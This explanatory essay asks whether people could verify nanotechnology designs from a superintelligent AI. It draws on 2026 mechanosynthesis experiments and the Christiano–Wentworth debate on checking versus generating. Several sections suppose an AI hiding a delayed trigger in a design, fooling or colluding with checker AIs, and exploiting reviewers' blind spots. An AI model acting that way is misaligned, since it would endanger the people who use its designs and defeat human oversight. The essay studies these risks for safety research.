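# Can humans safely adopt nanotechnology designed by a superintelligent AI, and what would verification require?

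## What would it mean to accept a nanotechnology design from an AI?

Atomically precise manufacturing is a proposed technology in which nanoscale machines guide molecules into place, so that the finished product matches its design atom by atom. The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in 1981. Nobody has built such a system, and scientists still disagree about whether it is possible. It interests people who study artificial intelligence because a superintelligent AI, one that far outperforms the best human engineers at design, might work out how to build one and give people the plans. People would then have to decide whether to use them. Verification means establishing, before anyone uses a design, that it has the properties people need, including that it won't behave dangerously. How much people could verify depends a good deal on what kind of machine the plans describe.

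### Molecular builders, natural and proposed

Every living cell already contains a programmable molecular builder, the ribosome. It moves along a strand of messenger RNA, a chemical copy of a gene, three letters at a time. Each triplet stands for one of about twenty amino acids, which are molecules of ten to twenty-five atoms. Carrier molecules bring the matching amino acid, the ribosome joins it to a growing chain, and the chain folds into a protein. Given a different message, the same ribosome makes a different protein. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the website accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, If Anyone Builds It, likens the ribosome to a universal 3D printer for the building blocks of life, essentially the same in porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria. Some of the proteins it makes then assemble other materials, such as bone and wood.

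The ribosome can only string amino acids together, and the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Drexler proposed to keep the ribosome's programmability but use stronger materials. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the technical book that most of the later argument centres on, he analysed machines with stiff parts that would bring reactive molecules together with a precision of about a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom. This is usually called mechanosynthesis, chemistry in which mechanical positioning determines which bonds form and where.

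In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler describes a process in which molecules are always bound to something, and machinery restricts how they can move so that the intended reaction happens when two of them meet. He rejects the picture, common in popular accounts, of tiny fingers that pick up loose atoms.

### One product, or a machine that makes products

An AI could hand over a design for a single product, such as the artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas, a long-standing collaborator of Drexler's, designed in 1998. It is a hollow sphere of diamond or sapphire, one micron across, that would hold gas at 1,000 atmospheres and deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. Nobody can make one, but someone checking the design would at least know to ask whether the shell can burst, whether the spheres clog small vessels, and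 what happens to them when they wear out.

A fabricator, by contrast, is a general-purpose machine that makes many different products from instructions and feedstock, the raw molecules it consumes. Drexler called it the assembler in 1986, and described it as a device that would bond atoms in almost any stable pattern. Later work has favoured desktop factories over microscopic machines that copy themselves, according to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a short survey by a charity evaluator, describes the mature version as a box the size of a desktop appliance or larger, in which arrays of nanoscale devices assemble whatever a data file specifies. According to *Nanosystems*, such equipment would make a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours. A production system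 could double its own capacity in about the same time, since one fabricator can make the parts for another.

To check a fabricator, people would need to know that it builds what its instructions call for and nothing else, and they would also need some view about everything that anyone might instruct it to build. Drexler has tried to narrow the second problem. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported his argument that large-scale molecular manufacturing needs no self-replicating machines, so it need not involve the "grey goo" he warned of in 1986, runaway replicators that consume the living world. He has also said that grey goo could not come about by accident and that somebody would have to design it deliberately. This is reassuring about human engineers working in the open, but less so when the designer is a superintelligent AI whose purposes are in doubt.

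### The state of the technology in 2026

Drexler expected in 1981 that designed proteins would provide the first tools, but protein design was painfully slow for four decades until AI sped it up. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting how a protein folds, and newer generative models now let researchers design proteins that have never existed in nature. Drexler thinks this approach is viable again, though he still sees several generations of materials and devices between today's proteins and a factory. The British research agency ARIA is spending £50 million on the next stage through its *Universal Fabricators* programme, which funds eleven teams that want to use proteins to assemble inorganic materials. The programme's targets are more modest than its name suggests: hollow optical fibres, filtering membranes and magnets without rare-earth metals. ARIA acknowledges that although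 designing one protein is now feasible, nobody can direct trillions of them to organise into a material large enough to hold.

DNA is a second construction material. In DNA origami, strands fold themselves in solution into a chosen shape, and researchers have made spheres, cubes, flasks and a device that attacked tumours in mice. MNT Weekly Delta (2026), a news digest, lists rules for faster folding with fewer failures and a method for planning micron-scale structures. These structures are useful parts, but they are soft and assemble themselves rather than being placed by a machine.

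The larger change has come in positional chemistry, where an instrument presses chosen molecules together at chosen spots. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and maps the atoms by measuring the tiny current that crosses the gap. The operator seldom knows how the atoms at the very end of the tip are arranged, which limits the microscope's use as a building tool. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) introduced a way around this problem. Tall molecules of known structure stand on a flat silicon surface, with a second flat piece of silicon above them. Each molecule acts as a tip that images the silicon above and can also react with it.

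*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, May 2026) describes how a team at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, used the method to build with carbon. Each molecular tool holds a pair of carbon atoms, attached to a small cage through a germanium atom and capped with iodine. The operators strip two hydrogen atoms from the target, which leaves two reactive silicon atoms. They remove the iodine cap, line the tool up with the target, set the voltage to zero and bring the surfaces together in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair. The carbon then bonds to the silicon. When the operators separate the surfaces, the bond between carbon and germanium is nearly always the one that breaks, so the carbon stays on the target. The team placed nine pairs (18 atoms) in the shape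 of an X. They also added pairs on top of other pairs to make chains of four carbon atoms.

The four steps in their sequence for building two such chains side by side succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time, so the whole eight-atom pattern comes out right about 70 per cent of the time. This is remarkable chemistry but still a long way from manufacturing. If every step worked 97 per cent of the time, a run of a hundred steps without repairs would succeed about once in twenty attempts. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, puts the assembler arm in Drexler's book at 4 million atoms; a later sketch of a similar device has 2,596.

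Better tools can raise the rates. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, describes work on bare silicon. The original tool sometimes left its carbon behind and sometimes pulled a silicon atom out, so the team could work toward a particular arrangement for about five steps at most. The chemists then redesigned the tool, chiefly by replacing the germanium atom with carbon. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 tries, and the team used it to cut patterns of about ten atoms. They could also remove stray silicon atoms left by an earlier step, a modest first form of error correction.

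The other gap is speed, since *Nanosystems* assumes that each device performs more than a million operations per second. Techno-Science's *Esta IA constrói um material, molécula por molécula* describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that learned by trial and reward how to push molecules across a copper surface. It took more than 25 hours and about 900 moves to arrange 37 molecules in a honeycomb. Each move took about a minute, and a human occasionally had to repair the tip.

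### The dispute over feasibility

The debate over whether such machines are possible predates these experiments. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued from 2001 that atoms would stick to any manipulator and that there was no room around a reaction for all the fingers needed to control it. Drexler answered that experimenters had already placed single atoms and that his tools did not need that many fingers. Rintamaki thinks Drexler made the stronger case. Nearly all the funding went to Smalley's kind of nanotechnology, which was small-scale chemistry and materials.

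The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its review of federal nanotechnology research, gave an expert opinion requested by the US Congress. According to GiveWell's summary, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but declined to rely on them. The committee wrote that the error rates, speeds and efficiencies of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended experiments, and the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes its call for demonstrations that would supply "ground truth for abstract models". Drexler calls these recommendations favourable and GiveWell calls the report inconclusive. I see no contradiction, because the committee considered the question open and wanted it tested.

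For a long time hardly anybody tried to build nanofactories. In 2023 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, reviewed the one organised attempt, a collaboration led by Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle to build with diamond. Their tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms failed four times in five in simulation, because the pair tended to come away with the tool. A later simulation showed it working every time, which titotal found hard to believe. Two tools that touched would fuse. The only experimental group, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond surfaces, got a few blurry images and switched to silicon. titotal guessed that at that rate of research, nanofactories were at least sixty years away, if they were possible.

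The 2026 results make part of this outdated. Placing one carbon pair had looked too hard, but CBN's team, which includes Freitas and Merkle, has now done it hundreds of times. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* presents the work as the start of an experimental answer to the old question of whether physics and chemistry permit reliable positional control outside the watery environment where enzymes work. That seems right, but it is only a start. The team worked at 4 degrees above absolute zero and on silicon, which titotal had already described as a much easier material. A working factory would also need a supply of feedstock, a source of power and many tools running in parallel, none of which the experiments covered.

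Calculations put the germanium–carbon and silicon–carbon bonds within about one per cent of each other in strength, with the germanium bond very slightly stronger. Those numbers would have given a designer little reason to expect the carbon to stay on the silicon, but in the experiment it did so more than nine times in ten. This result bears on whether to trust designs on paper, though people disagree about how far a superintelligent AI could do without such experiments.

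In the blog post *grey goo is unlikely* (2023), bhauth raises a more basic objection to microscopic self-replicating machines that would outdo living cells. Small parts clump together, bhauth argues, unless water fills the space between them. In water, only enzymes or something very like them can select and drive reactions, and an enzyme has to change shape to work. Anything that flexible shakes violently at room temperature, so a rigid arm with such a tool at its end can't reliably put an atom in the right place, and no position sensor the size of a protein exists to correct it. A vacuum would do away with the water, but a cell-sized machine would leak and would not have enough energy to keep pumping. bhauth concludes that the nanobot would need most of the equipment of a cell and would gain nothing from the arms.

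I think the natural reply from Drexler's side is that this is a stronger case against free-living nanobots than against a factory, since a desktop machine can keep its pumps and coolers outside the nanoscale parts. CBN's laboratory already works in a cold vacuum. One commenter under the post complained that bhauth rules out each departure from biology separately and never considers several at once. The commenter also suggested that dry machines might be worth having for making expensive products such as computers, even if they are poor at copying themselves.

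bhauth may be right that nothing much better than a cell can exist, but *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* points out that cells are already formidable. A gram of DNA can store roughly 215 petabytes, enough for the plans of a great many large machines, so in principle somebody could design a social species whose inherited behaviour includes building a nuclear power plant. Such a species is far-fetched and would spread more slowly than grey goo, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Algae are solar-powered factories a few microns wide that double their numbers in less than a day. If an AI could design new organisms like these, people would face the same decision as if it had designed diamond gears. bhauth thinks grey goo isn't worth worrying about, but considers artificial pathogens a major concern and does not deny that a superintelligent AI could find other ways to do great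 harm.

### The 2022 exchange on LessWrong

The 2022 post "We will be around in 30 years" on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, argued against the view that advanced AI is bound to kill everyone. A commenter asked its defenders to set aside whether an AI could develop nanotechnology in secret, and to suppose that it had solved the problem and supplied the schematics for fabricators. How would people end up not building them?

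One commenter replied that people would verify the designs, perhaps with help from AI, and reject any that looked dangerous or that they could not understand. They would also commit to destroying the AI if it gave them something bad enough. One objection was that the AI would supply a design for a general fabricator, so there would be no particular product to inspect. Another was that a design people could easily understand would not be powerful enough to be worth having. Someone else doubted the second objection because some mathematical problems have answers that are very hard to find but easy to check, and much of engineering is similar.

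Others wanted to monitor what went into a nanofactory. One of them said that trying to synthesise dangerous bacterial DNA would set off alarms, and that nanofactories could have controls too. A critic asked who would write those controls, arguing that software security is still poor after years of trial and error and that a hostile AI would need only one flaw. Those in favour of monitoring did not see how a single flaw would kill everybody at once.

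Another proposal was to have a second, adversarial AI check the first one's work. Critics expected the first AI to fool the checker as well as the humans. The proposal's defender guessed that the next objection would be that the two AIs might conspire, and found it unconvincing. One participant thought the checker would have its own reasons to protect people, since the first AI might otherwise destroy it, but conceded that the two might make a deal instead.

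The most technical proposal would require every design to come with formal proofs of its safety properties, which an ordinary computer program could check. A sceptic accepted this approach for mathematics but not for physical systems, arguing that nobody can tell without experiments whether a molecule will work as intended in the human body, and that a nanosystem would be at least as hard to predict. A more modest proposal, made in response, was to give the AI a thousand vaccine formulas or steelmaking processes that human researchers had devised, and ask it only which would work best. A false answer would then result in one failed test.

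The participants also never agreed on how much time people would have to act. Some expected the factories to take years to build, which would leave time to consult other AIs or threaten to disconnect the first one. Their opponents asked who would do this. They believed that the leading laboratories were not the most worried ones, and that the AI would meanwhile be curing cancer and producing persuasive arguments for its own safety.

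### Three dangers

Part of the trouble in that thread was that people were guarding against different dangers. An alarm on DNA orders defends against a dangerous customer, while the reply about a single flaw assumed that the designer was dangerous.

An honest error occurs when the AI produces a dangerous design without intending to. For example, the AI might intend Freitas's artificial blood cell to carry oxygen, but its model of blood chemistry could omit a slow reaction that weakens the shell. The spheres would then begin to burst after some years in the body.

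Misuse occurs when a design works as described but people use it to cause harm. A fabricator installed to make hospital equipment could also make new kinds of drone, or centrifuges for enriching uranium, two military uses that GiveWell singles out as worrying. An inspector could check every atom of that fabricator and find nothing wrong, because the danger depends on who can give it instructions and which ones it will carry out.

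Sabotage means that the AI has deliberately hidden a harmful function in the design. For example, the blood cells could carry oxygen perfectly in every trial but contain a timer that opens all of them on the same day, once millions of people have had the treatment. Longer trials are a sensible precaution against the shell that weakens by accident, and an honest AI would help plan them, but a sabotaging AI could set the timer for after the trials end.

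## Is checking a design easier than producing one?

Plans for vetting a superintelligent AI's designs rely on people being able to judge work they could not have done themselves. Nobody today could design a working fabricator, but a team of chemists might be able to tell a safe design from a dangerous one. Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, who both do alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), have disagreed publicly about this since 2022. They first debated whether checking work is generally easier than doing it, then soon turned to the harder question of whether it is still easier when whoever did the work is trying to fool the checker.

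### Christiano's examples

Christiano was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that people could not check any AI output powerful enough to be decisive. He thought experience in nearly every field of research and development contradicted this, and he gave several examples. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. A customer can judge software by using it, asking how it works and running the tests that came with it. Confirming that general relativity explains the observations is far easier than inventing the theory. Engineers can tell that a processor works without knowing how to build one. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, made a similar claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He would have AI produce most alignment research while people concentrate on evaluating it, which he considers a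 lot easier.

Some of these examples depend on having the finished product to test. Christiano called the processor case completely clear if the judge can run experiments on the chip. He thought the claim almost certainly held for a design and a manufacturing process too, but said he had less first-hand experience of that. People deciding whether to build an AI's nanotechnology would have only the design.

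The answer also varies by task. Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that anyone can check a completed sudoku in moments, whereas checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Testing a new diet takes years, far longer than proposing one. Freitas's artificial blood cell would need both quick and slow checks. Engineers could calculate fairly quickly whether a perfect diamond shell withstands 1,000 atmospheres, but they might need years to learn what worn-out spheres do inside a patient.

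Even in mathematics, where checking is most trusted, people can accept a result without learning much from it. In September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have so far gained very little insight from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

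### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth thinks the familiar examples of work that is easy to check are a biased sample. People hand over work when they can tell whether the result is good, so the tasks that come to mind are mostly ones that are easy to check. He expects that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find it was worse than it needed to be, in some way he had never noticed. A badly placed desk and screen give their owner a sore neck, but only after hours of work, and the owner may not connect the two. The manufacturer has little reason to fix a fault that doesn't affect sales. In cases like this, the hard part is mostly knowing what to ask, and a checker needs expertise for that just as the maker does.

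Some readers replied that finding out whether a chair is comfortable is much easier than building one. That is true, but it doesn't answer Wentworth, because checking can be far easier than designing and still be too hard to rely on, as one participant pointed out. Wentworth adds that with a dangerous technology, a single property that people can't check is enough to cause trouble if their survival depends on it.

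Reviewing a report of a clinical trial is surely easier than running the trial, but in one study of a medical journal's reviewers, a typical reviewer missed about two thirds of the major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes the study, in which the journal asked 607 reviewers to assess three trial reports to which researchers had deliberately added nine major errors. The reviewers found about 2.6 to 3 of the nine on average, depending on the paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review.

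### What the theory of computation supports

People who think checking is easier often appeal to a class of problems that computer scientists call NP. Suppose you have six weights, of 7, 11, 18, 26, 35 and 41 grams, and want to know whether some of them add up to 70. There are 64 possible selections, so finding the right one takes some searching, but adding 11, 18 and 41 is enough to confirm that they work. With a hundred weights there are more than a million trillion trillion selections, but checking a proposed one still takes at most 99 additions.

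NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate, such as the list of three weights, that a computer can check quickly. No certificate passes the check if the correct answer is no. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. The smaller class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find. Nobody has proved this, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

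Wentworth argues that a proof that P and NP differ would not help much here. By definition, NP contains only problems whose yes answers are easy to check, so the proof would show that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve. This leaves open whether "is this fabricator safe?" is a problem of that kind. Another participant observed that it isn't yet a computational problem, because nobody has defined "safe" precisely.

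He then offered a problem in which producing a solution is easier than checking one. If someone asks for a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, anyone can write one that prints "hello" and stops. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

If such a procedure, H, existed, a programmer could build it into a new program, D. D takes the text of a program and uses H to predict whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H predicts halting, and halts if H predicts running forever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so a procedure that is always right cannot exist.

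Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its wording, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Never sends the harmful command" is one example. If we cut off a program that may or may not halt from the outside world and add the harmful command after its last step, the combined program sends the command if and only if the original halts. A perfect detector of harmful programs would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

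The theorem rules out a single procedure that handles all programs, but it implies nothing about any particular design. Anyone can see that the "hello" program halts, and programmers have proved much more complicated properties of particular programs. The theorem also allows a cautious procedure that sometimes answers "don't know" or rejects some safe programs along with the dangerous ones. It applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, whereas a real controller has a fixed amount, so in principle a checker could work through every state the controller can be in. This is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has around 10^2466 possible states.

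So the theorem rules out a method that can take any control program the AI sends, however it is written, and always return the right verdict. People may still be able to verify an AI's nanotechnology without such a method.

A more technical reply to Wentworth was that, for any fixed problem, checking is never harder than solving, because a checker can always ignore the proposed answer and solve the problem again. This is correct, but people who could redo a superintelligent AI's work would not need the AI.

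### "It works" and "it never causes harm"

The halting example matters mainly because the checker has to deal with every case. An engineer can show that a controller works on one input by running it on that input, but showing that no input ever causes harm requires an argument that also covers the inputs nobody tried.

Suppose each artificial blood cell has a controller that reads a 64-bit number combining the measurements from its chemical sensors. There are 2^64 possible readings, or about 18 billion billion. At a billion tests a second, one test rig would need about 585 years to try them all. If only one reading opens the shell, a year of testing has about a one in 585 chance of finding it.

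A million rigs working in parallel would finish in about five hours, so a well-funded laboratory might be able to test every 64-bit reading. But if the controller's response also depends on the previous reading, there are 2^128 pairs of readings to test, and the same rigs would need more than ten million billion years. The sabotaged blood cell that opens on a particular date has a trigger of this general kind, because the date is also an input and the trials cover only the dates on which they run.

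Danger is easier to demonstrate than safety. One harmful input proves that a design is dangerous, and anyone with a good enough model of the device can check it. Safety has to hold for every input, so no single input can prove it. Similarly, no selection of the six weights adds up to 80, but a single selection can't show this.

Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives a much larger example. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, and anyone with the data could add up its length. Proving that no shorter trip existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. The researchers established lower limits on the length of every possible route, and within about three months they knew that a better one could save at most a hundredth of one per cent. People can sometimes prove that something never happens,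 but this requires a precisely defined problem and an argument that covers all the cases at once.

### Sending it back

Christiano replied to the halting example that nobody has to accept a program they can't judge. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.000001 inches, he can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Similarly, somebody might give him a program that searches for a contradiction in the basic axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. He would refuse it and ask for another, because running it can't show that it will never stop.

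This is a good answer to Rice's theorem. It lets the reviewer accept only designs whose behaviour is plain, though that means turning down some safe designs, possibly including all the useful ones. It doesn't protect against a design whose behaviour seems plain to the reviewer but isn't. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians thought they understood it, so they had no reason to reject it, and it was eleven years before one of them found the gap.

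### Confirming a flaw

Christiano agreed that finding a security flaw in software can be extremely hard, because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw while a defender has to look everywhere. But he argued that once somebody points to a flaw, others can usually confirm it fairly easily. If AI systems did the searching, people would only have to judge whether each reported flaw was real. Experiments are needed to measure how well AI critics find flaws. Christiano asked the sceptics for a software vulnerability that remains hard to confirm even after someone has explained it.

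Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write short, readable programs in the language C that look innocent but do something malicious. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) describes the 2015 scenario, in which two countries were dismantling their nuclear weapons. An inspector's program would compare a warhead's radiation with a reference pattern and answer only yes or no, to avoid revealing how the weapon was built. Entrants had to write a comparison that worked properly in ordinary use but accepted a fake under conditions that the host country could arrange.

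There were more than 40 entries. Linus Åkesson won with about 60 lines of code in which two parts of the program use different formats for the numbers they exchange. As a result, the comparison ignores half of the measurements and reduces the differences among the rest. The host could remove most of the nuclear material and still get a yes. Apart from the mismatch, the program uses a standard method that would not make a reviewer suspicious. The contest's sponsor, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, noted in *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that there were no standards for writing or reviewing code for arms control inspections.

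Christiano had looked at some results of the contest and thought laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Åkesson's program fits that description, since a C programmer who is told about the mismatch can check it by comparing a few lines. But the judges, unlike a real inspector, knew that every entry contained a trap and had the entrant's explanation of it in a separate file. The rules also gave extra points for a flaw that could plausibly pass as an honest mistake, so even an inspector who found one might not know whether to correct the program or stop trusting the programmer.

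Knowing only that a flaw exists may not be enough to find it. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports an experiment in which 146 people, most of them working software developers, reviewed code with a planted vulnerability. For 80 of them it was SQL injection, a well-known flaw in which text typed by a user can become part of a database command. The other 66 reviewed code that failed to check a quantity the user supplied, a less familiar flaw with the same underlying cause. In the first review, 52 of the 80 found the SQL injection, but only 14 of the 66 found the other flaw.

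The researchers then told those who had missed the vulnerability that it was there, and asked them to look again. Of the remaining 28, 13 found the SQL injection (46 per cent), but only 7 of the remaining 52 found the less familiar flaw (13 per cent). Christiano's argument therefore needs a critic who can say where the problem is and how it does harm. The results also suggest that more reviewers with the same training would help less than one might hope, because they would tend to miss the same things.

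Even a specific and correct objection has to reach someone willing to act on it. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, describes a nonsensical paper on P and NP that a journal published after peer review. Specialists explained the problem to the editors and asked them to retract the paper, but the editor-in-chief refused.

Flaws may also be easier to demonstrate in software than in molecular machines. Christiano noted that a critic whose reasoning is too hard to follow can prove the point by attacking the program. A critic of a nanotechnology design might have to build the device or trust a simulation. In CBN's experiments, the calculated bond strengths were too close together to predict where the carbon would end up. A critic who predicted a dangerous reaction from figures that close might be right but unable to convince anyone without an experiment.

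### An adversary who studies the reviewer

Wentworth doubted that sending unclear work back would be enough against a designer who wants to deceive. Such a designer looks for cases that will fool both the reviewer and the reviewer's tools, and the reviewer won't think to send those back. He also thought the everyday examples depended on low stakes. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one because nobody expects the reviewer to catch everything. If missing an error carried the death penalty, he suggested, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that under such a rule nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that people need only a good chance of catching fraud to delegate work to AI.

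For most work, reviewers may not need to catch every flaw. If an AI submits a hundred research papers and reviewers catch a third of the fraudulent ones, they soon learn that the AI commits fraud. But a fabricator design might be a single submission, and a flaw in it could do irreversible harm before anyone learned from it. A one in three chance of catching the flaw might deter a designer who feared discovery, but passing such a review would be a poor reason to build the machine.

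Christiano asked for examples of flaws that are hard to confirm. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. He pointed to jury trials, where a lawyer can explain exactly what is wrong with the other side's case and the jurors may still reach the wrong verdict.

Christiano thought researchers could still investigate the question. They could look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and see how quickly the examples run out. They could also work in fields where the truth eventually becomes known, as when somebody breaks into a supposedly secure program. Christiano framed the question as one about slightly superhuman AI, and his proposal is a sensible way to learn about flaws that people or such systems can devise. It would be less reassuring about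 an AI that far outperforms its reviewers, because the sample might never include the flaws it hides best.

### Which dangers the arguments cover

Christiano's case is strongest when the AI's errors are honest. An AI that isn't trying to deceive reviewers can simplify a design at their request and tell them which of its assumptions it trusts least. Its mistakes aren't aimed at the reviewers' blind spots, so a second team with different training has a fair chance of finding what the first one missed. But some honest mistakes would probably still get through. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without intending to sabotage the work. Much of that research consists of tasks without clear criteria for success, on which human judgement errs systematically,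 and reviewers who share a bias won't correct one another. Reviewers can measure how much oxygen an artificial blood cell carries against a clear criterion, but judging whether anyone has thought of all the ways it could harm a patient over thirty years is closer to the tasks the paper describes.

Wentworth's points about adversaries apply to sabotage. Sending designs back could even help a saboteur, because each refusal gives the AI information about what the reviewers look for. Christiano's observation that flaws are easy to confirm still helps, but only if a critic other than the designer can find the flaw and is willing to report it.

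Neither of them was discussing misuse, which even a perfect check of the blueprint would not prevent. But showing that a fabricator will refuse all dangerous orders raises the problem of covering every input again. Even if the designer is entirely honest, the machine's own users could search for an input that gets through.

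## Could people understand such a design well enough to judge it?

In the 2022 LessWrong thread, one commenter proposed that people reject any nanotechnology design that looked dangerous or that they could not understand. Applying this rule takes no new mathematics or laboratory. It also seems cautious, since a reviewer who cannot follow a design has to reject it. How well it would work depends on what the reviewer needs to understand. Someone can know how every part of a machine moves and why the machine does its job without knowing what else it will do once people use it.

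### Yudkowsky's case against human review

The best-known argument against relying on such a rule is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent AI searches through options that people never consider, so nobody can check them all mentally. The effects of its proposal also depend on the real world, which people know only in part, so they can't tell from the proposal whether the consequences will be good. If the AI achieves something that people could not have achieved themselves, it must have known something they didn't, which makes it hard for them to work out everything its plan will do.

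That last step needs care, because the missing knowledge could be harmless. The AI might know only which of a vast number of ordinary arrangements works, and people could confirm that once they saw it. Yudkowsky needs the stronger claim that the design would exploit facts about how the world works that people don't know. He says that people in the thirteenth century, given a correct design for an air conditioner, would not understand from it why the air comes out cold.

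An air conditioner compresses a vapour, which turns to liquid outdoors and gives off heat. The liquid then flows into a section of pipe at lower pressure, where it evaporates and takes up heat from the room. The machine works because evaporation absorbs heat and because a liquid boils at a lower temperature when the pressure drops, but a drawing of the pump and pipes shows neither fact.

A good teacher could fill in much of this. Medieval readers knew that wet skin feels cold in the wind, and they could have learned the rest from small experiments. Yudkowsky doesn't think the important ideas are beyond human minds either. He says that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that work, they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. But here the AI would be writing the textbook. If it were honest, people could learn each principle,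 test it on something harmless and then return to the design. A sabotaging AI could teach them in the same way but leave out the one effect that its hidden function relied on.

Even a complete theory of refrigeration would not have been enough to judge whether air conditioners were safe. Around 1930, chemists looking for a refrigerant that was neither poisonous nor flammable chose dichlorodifluoromethane, a molecule of five atoms, and it worked as they intended. More than forty years later, in 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that compounds of this kind drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight releases chlorine from them and the chlorine destroys ozone. The chemists had made an honest error, because they understood their machine very well but the upper atmosphere much less well.

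### Reading a blueprint without knowing what it does

A fabricator's plans might specify the position of every atom and still leave reviewers unsure what the machine would do. Biologists already face this problem with DNA, which they can read letter by letter without always knowing what it does. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and cut the list to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists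 adapted for editing genes.

Anthropic's scientists then confirmed in the laboratory that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*. They still don't know what the system does in nature, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had studied the same sequences for a doctorate in Copenhagen, disputes that the discovery was new. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that Anthropic credits earlier researchers with identifying the enzyme and claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it.

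The comparison with an AI's design is loose, since evolution produced this system and Claude only found it. A designer would presumably know what its machine was for and could explain it. Biologists also had this problem long before they had AI. They first described CRISPR's repeats in 1987 and needed another twenty years to show experimentally that bacteria use them to fight viruses. But the case does show that specialists may learn little from a full sequence, even when they have every reason to look closely and nobody is trying to mislead them. If an AI's first nanotechnology consisted of new proteins or organisms, reviewers would face the same difficulty and have to take the designer's word for much of the explanation.

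### Radio chips that their designers can't explain

Engineers sometimes build things they don't understand, provided they can measure how well those things work. Passives, the metal structures on a radio chip that shape signals without amplifying them, are a clear recent example. An engineer normally assembles them from familiar coils, capacitors and lines. In inverse design, the engineer instead specifies the desired behaviour, and a computer searches for a layout that produces it. The computer works on a grid of tiles, each either metal or empty, and the result looks like a QR code. A grid of 18 by 18 tiles allows 2^324 layouts, or about 10^97, so even the fastest search can try only a tiny fraction of them. A human designer would never have thought of most of the layouts the search tries.

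Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, which helped pioneer the approach, applied neural networks to it in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The chips the team manufactured outperformed existing ones, but Live Science quotes Sengupta as saying, "Humans cannot really understand them." He also cautioned that many of the algorithm's designs did not work and that human designers still had to correct its mistakes.

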